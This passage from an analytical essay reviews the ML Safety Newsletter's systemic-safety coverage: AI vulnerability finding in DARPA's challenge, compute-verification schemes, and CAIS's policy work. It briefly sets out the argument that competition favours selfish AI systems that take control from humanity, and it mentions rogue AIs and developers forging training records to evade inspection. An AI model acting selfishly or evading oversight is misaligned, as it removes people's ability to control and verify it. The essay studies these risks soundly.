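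To see how much of this was due to AI, Zhang and colleagues ran an older technique, fuzzing, on the same software. Fuzzing runs a program on automatically varied inputs until one makes it fail, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any language model. The competitors found 22 of the remaining 29, and Zhang and colleagues give most of the credit for those to language models, which could work out what kind of input a program took.

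The ranking is a poor guide to which method was best. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80 per cent more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. The second- and third-placed systems performed worse from partway through, probably because one task needed about a terabyte of disk space.

Patch quality is a more serious problem. Of the patches from the two highest-scoring teams, 16 to 21 per cent were faulty. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler AI coding tools, and experts found that 38 to 46 per cent of the tools' patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause. One stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. A maintainer who trusts the automatic checks would install such patches and believe the problem was solved.

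DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important software outside the competition. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Hendrycks and colleagues asked for "clearly defensive" research. Writing patches fits that description, but finding flaws automatically does not, because finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it as well as in fixing it. The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded systems for producing inputs that trigger flaws, and the finalists had to release their systems for anyone to use.

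One reply is that defenders can patch quickly. If attackers and defenders both had all seven systems from the final, the systems would find 54 flaws, but defenders could patch 43 of them, leaving attackers with 11. This works only if defenders patch the flaws before attackers exploit them. The average patch took 45 minutes, but that doesn't include the time maintainers need to check it or the months some users take to install it. The systems also left a larger share of real flaws unpatched, 13 of 25.

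Another reply is that defenders can have early access. An AI company can give its strongest model to the maintainers of important software before selling it to everyone else. Even without early access, maintainers have a head start because they can scan new code before they publish it. Two thirds of the scored tasks in the final tested this by having systems examine a recent change instead of a whole program. Language models were especially useful in these tasks, which accounted for 15 of the 22 flaws that the teams found and fuzzing missed.

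Early access to the best model helps defenders less when attackers don't need that model. CAIS reported in September 2026 that hackers had used the Chinese model DeepSeek, and argued that models behind the frontier can raise the threat just by letting human hackers attack more often. Many maintainers are volunteers who could not afford to run the finalists' systems, which used rented computing clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task.

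In December 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* summarised a more general case for defence, from an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin distrusts both unrestrained technological development and government control of AI, and proposes speeding up the technologies that protect people. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential development. He argues that AI could help defenders fix security flaws before anyone exploits them, and hopes that some systems can become provably secure. He also wants better tools for finding the truth, such as prediction markets, so his proposals include both of the 2021 paper's research programmes.

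The editors were sympathetic, but they didn't explain in the summary how to tell in advance which technologies favour defence. That can be hard to judge, as it is for flaw-finding tools. In a follow-up that Bitcoinist covered, Buterin wrote that "we can't just accelerate the good" and added calls for liability rules and regulation to his proposal.

Proofs of security fit his idea better than finding flaws does. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws, within stated limits, without giving attackers a list of weaknesses to try. But it covers only the property someone chose to prove, and it protects only people who run the proved version.

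Attackers are already gaining from AI. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) headlined an issue of its AI Safety Newsletter "AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure", and in late October another headline mentioned fears of a "Hackpocalypse". The 2021 paper had called the severity of this risk speculative, but its warning that AI could lower the skill needed for hacking has, by CAIS's account, come true. CAIS's *Cybersecurity and AI* argues that organisations often fail to use the best practices they already have, let alone what AI will add. Where that is the problem, getting people to install existing fixes would probably do more good than a better tool for finding flaws.

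## From technical tools to institutions, and whether the newsletter anticipated CAIS's policy work

Whether people install the fixes they already have depends on habits, incentives and rules. Around the start of 2023, the newsletter's editors began to include research on these factors under systemic safety.

### Rules among artificial agents

In issue 7, the Center for AI Safety described an experiment on social norms. The editors wondered whether apparently pointless customs, such as restrictions on food or clothing, had helped societies learn to enforce important rules. If so, such customs might also help future AI agents cooperate.

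In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put groups of eight AI agents in a simple game world, where they learned by trial and error to collect berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry was worth only 1 point to it. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which kind was poisonous.

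Agents could also fire a beam at each other. The shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some groups only the poisonous berry was taboo, in others a harmless berry was taboo as well, and in the rest there were no taboos. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the others saw it change colour, and whoever hit it with the beam received the 35 points it lost, for a net gain of 15.

Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. A taboo helped because punishment could come much sooner than the poison's effects. The groups with the extra, pointless taboo avoided the poison best, probably because they had more offences to practise punishing. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into shooting at innocent agents, but none of the groups with both did.

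The editors did not mention that each correct punishment lost the group 20 points overall, about as much as a poisoned agent loses on seven berries. The extra taboo raised a group's total score only in the middle of training, and Köster and colleagues wrote the taboos into the game themselves. Their experiment is therefore evidence about how agents learn to enforce rules, but not about how a society arrives at good ones.

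In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) hoped that richer simulations could one day test real policies, such as a tax code. Such simulations would be tools for institutions, much like those described in the 2021 paper, though they are a distant prospect.

### Systems safety engineering

An item in Issue 8 of the ML Safety Newsletter came closer to real organisations. It described a paper recommending that researchers analyse ML models with the methods of systems safety engineering, which many industries already use. These methods apply the systems view of accidents and include corporations among a system's parts.

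At the power company from the earlier example, the software designers might assume that staff will check any unusual order, while the staff assume that the software has already checked it. The power could then go out even though everyone did their job as they understood it. A clearer procedure would fix this without machine learning. The 2021 definition of systemic safety covered only uses of ML, so this item went beyond it.

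### Verifying large training runs

In issue 9 (April 2023), the editors of the ML Safety Newsletter discussed rules that governments might impose. They expected organisations with a strong safety culture to adopt costly safety techniques voluntarily, but thought that others would be reluctant and that some might train models for malicious purposes. Governments could set requirements for large training runs, but they would need a way to check compliance.

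Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one (Chinchilla is a language model). He took nuclear inspections as his precedent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, so it isn't enough to know where the equipment is. His scheme has five steps:

1. Governments record who owns each specialised AI chip, starting from the few factories able to make them.
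2. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it and copies the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from its memory. The developer stores the copy. The chip or a trusted server stores a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and versions of the model saved along the way.
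4. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides test it by repeating parts of the training on an isolated set of computers that both trust. The inspectors learn whether the run followed the rules, but they don't see the data or the model.

A random sample is enough because a large run leaves traces on many chips. Suppose that a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, which is enough for about 10²⁵ calculations. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds recent evidence is

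*q* = (314 ÷ 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.003

and inspectors who check *s* chips miss all of the evidence with probability (1 − *q*)^*s*. To get that down to 10 per cent, they need about 770 inspections a year. A run the size of the one behind GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needs only about ten chips for a year, and to catch it they would need about 24,300. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ calculations anywhere in a world with 10 million faster chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

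These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the permitted size, because a copy saved before a run passes the limit can't show that the run broke it. The scheme also assumes that dangerous models will continue to need large runs on specialised chips, and that governments can find those chips. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features. Shavit knew of no reliable way for a chip to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Once somebody has trained a forbidden model, the scheme can't stop others from copying it. The editors of issue 9 also pointed out that there were no standards yet for what counts as a safe training run.

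The transcript is probably the weakest part, because a developer could forge one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which the editors covered in issue 10, looked for ways to catch forgeries. They found that a language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and that this advantage then fades. For a piece of text *d* and a saved version of the model *W*, they defined

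memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen text − error on *d*

If the transcript is genuine, memorisation of each batch of text peaks in the version of the model saved just after that batch. The peak is missing if the developer made up the saved version or skipped the batch. Choi and colleagues also had the developer compute the data's order from a hash of the data, which prevents a cheat from later arranging harmless-looking text so that it appears to produce the forbidden model.

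Running these tests on 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, not counting any parts of it that inspectors repeat. The tests caught all published forgery methods, but only on small models with at most a billion parameters (learned numbers).

Secret additions are harder to catch, because inspectors can't test for text they don't know about. They would have to repeat the part of the training where the data was added, and they would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places. In issue 10, the Center for AI Safety suggested that techniques like these could help developers prove they hadn't trained on copyrighted data. However, Choi and colleagues list copyright violations among the things their method cannot yet detect. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so the data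 don't exist in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this gap matters more than it did in 2023.

Both papers are technical, like the forecasting and cyberdefense work. But proof of compliance is of little use until there is a rule or agreement to comply with, whereas a hospital can use a software patch without one.

### Catastrophic risks and a second newsletter

Issue 9 also summarized a conceptual paper from CAIS. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that competition will lead people to keep and copy the AI systems that compete best, so systems that are efficient and selfish, in the sense of furthering their own spread, will become more common. Humanity could then lose control to a large population of agents without any single system seizing power.

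The argument is weak in its step from competition to selfishness. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile, and buyers may likewise prefer AI systems that do as they are told. The argument is stronger if competition is so fierce that buyers can't be choosy.

The editors placed that paper after the systemic safety items. In issue 10 (September 2023), they put *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), also from CAIS, inside the systemic safety section. The overview covers malicious use, competitive pressures, organisational safety and rogue AIs. Rogue AIs would have gone under alignment in the 2021 scheme, so by then the section covered catastrophic risk in general. It also included items on chatbots that might help people misuse biology, four kinds of international institution that could make AI development safer, and societal-scale risks.

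The remedies had changed too. The Center for AI Safety listed eight suggestions when it summarised the overview in its other newsletter. Two, safety research and defences against biological and cyber attacks, involve building things. The other six are rules or practices for companies and governments, including legal liability, audits before release and human control of critical decisions.

The AI Safety Newsletter started on 10 April 2023, and CAIS promised that it would be more frequent, less technical and broader in scope than the ML Safety Newsletter. It had passed twenty issues by the time issue 10 of the older newsletter came out. Its headlines covered Senate hearings, White House commitments and the UK's AI summit, and readers could now follow legislation there. The two newsletters still overlapped, since the new one also reported attacks on language models and the older one linked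 to papers on international institutions.

### CAIS's policy work

At the end of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (2023) described its work as covering three areas: research, field-building and advocacy. Its best-known advocacy was a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The president of the European Commission later quoted it in full in a major speech. CAIS also advised the British government before its AI summit, sent the US government a proposed regulatory framework, and helped start a $20 million research fund at the National Science Foundation.

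CAIS began lobbying in 2024. According to the Center for AI Safety (2024), its new Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The fund also campaigned for $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. CAIS counts this campaign as a success, though its own review is weak evidence of how much difference the campaign made.

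### Did the newsletter anticipate this work?

The claim that the newsletter anticipated CAIS's policy work could mean that it covered the same subjects earlier, that it used the same reasoning earlier, or that it caused the later work.

Compute verification is the best example of a subject the editors covered before CAIS worked on it. They covered it in April 2023, and sixteen months later CAIS held a workshop on governing AI chips with 14 professors who specialise in hardware security. Much of the other coverage came too late to anticipate CAIS's work. The editors published issue 10, with its items on catastrophic risk and international institutions, about four months after the extinction statement. CAIS wrote about biological misuse in the AI Safety Newsletter in June, three months before the editors covered it in the ML Safety Newsletter. Issues 2 to 4 had almost nothing on systemic safety,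 and the systemic safety items in the first ten issues include nothing resembling SB 1047.

The reasoning behind systemic safety came closer to anticipating CAIS's policy work. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2021 that poor decisions by institutions can make even a reliable technology dangerous, and CAIS's advocacy rests on much the same premise. But they wanted researchers to build better tools for decision-makers, whereas CAIS later wanted governments to constrain AI developers. Somebody could accept the premise and still oppose SB 1047, for instance because they think badly informed legislators write bad laws.

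Issues 8 and 9 closed part of that gap, but Hendrycks had already gone further in a June 2022 paper with Mazeika. They distinguished the risks of a single AI system from those of the organisation running it, and both from society-wide risks such as an arms race. They also suggested that methods for detecting unusual behaviour might be ready for regulators to adopt in a future crisis. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites their paper, so the 2022 work has a documented link to CAIS's later work that doesn't depend on the newsletter.

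The ML Safety course, which CAIS developed in the summer of 2022, also ended with hazards such as weaponised AI and human dependence on machines. In the February 2023 talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) explained systemic safety in terms of "better institutions" and called AI safety a "sociotechnical problem". He then spent most of the talk on the other three areas because his audience was technical.

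He seems to have made the same choice in 2021. In the fifth post of the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks and his co-author explained that much of the academic audience for *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The newsletter had much the same audience, so its early issues are a poor guide to what he believed at the time. Its scope may have widened in 2023 partly because he became more willing to print views he already held.

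ChatGPT can't have inspired arguments he published in June 2022, because OpenAI didn't release it until that November. Its release could well explain why the editors became more willing to print such material, and it surely helps explain why governments were ready to listen.

There is little evidence that the newsletter caused the policy work. Neither of CAIS's annual reviews traces a statement, a bill or a workshop to anything in it. The 2023 review mentions the two newsletters, but as a way of informing the public. Hendrycks led both the newsletter and the organisation, so the newsletter and the policy work would have resembled each other even if the newsletter had influenced nobody. The policy work came first in at least one case, the National Science Foundation fund that CAIS helped to start, which issue 9 then reported under "Other Systemic Safety News".

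### What survived

The term "systemic safety" faded from use sooner than the ideas it covered. In 2024 CAIS ran SafeBench, a competition offering $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks in four categories: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications". The new name suits the original programme of building useful tools, but it is a poor fit for international institutions and corporate culture.

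CAIS's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), covers those broader subjects at greater length, with separate chapters on safety engineering, collective action problems and governance. Its chapter on single-agent safety cites the 2021 paper.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, is almost entirely about states. It proposes that they deter one another from racing to build superintelligent AI, keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and use AI to strengthen their economies and militaries. It also calls for keeping track of advanced chips, the first step in Shavit's scheme. Shavit wanted to know what the chips' owners were training, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly wanted to keep the chips out of the wrong hands.
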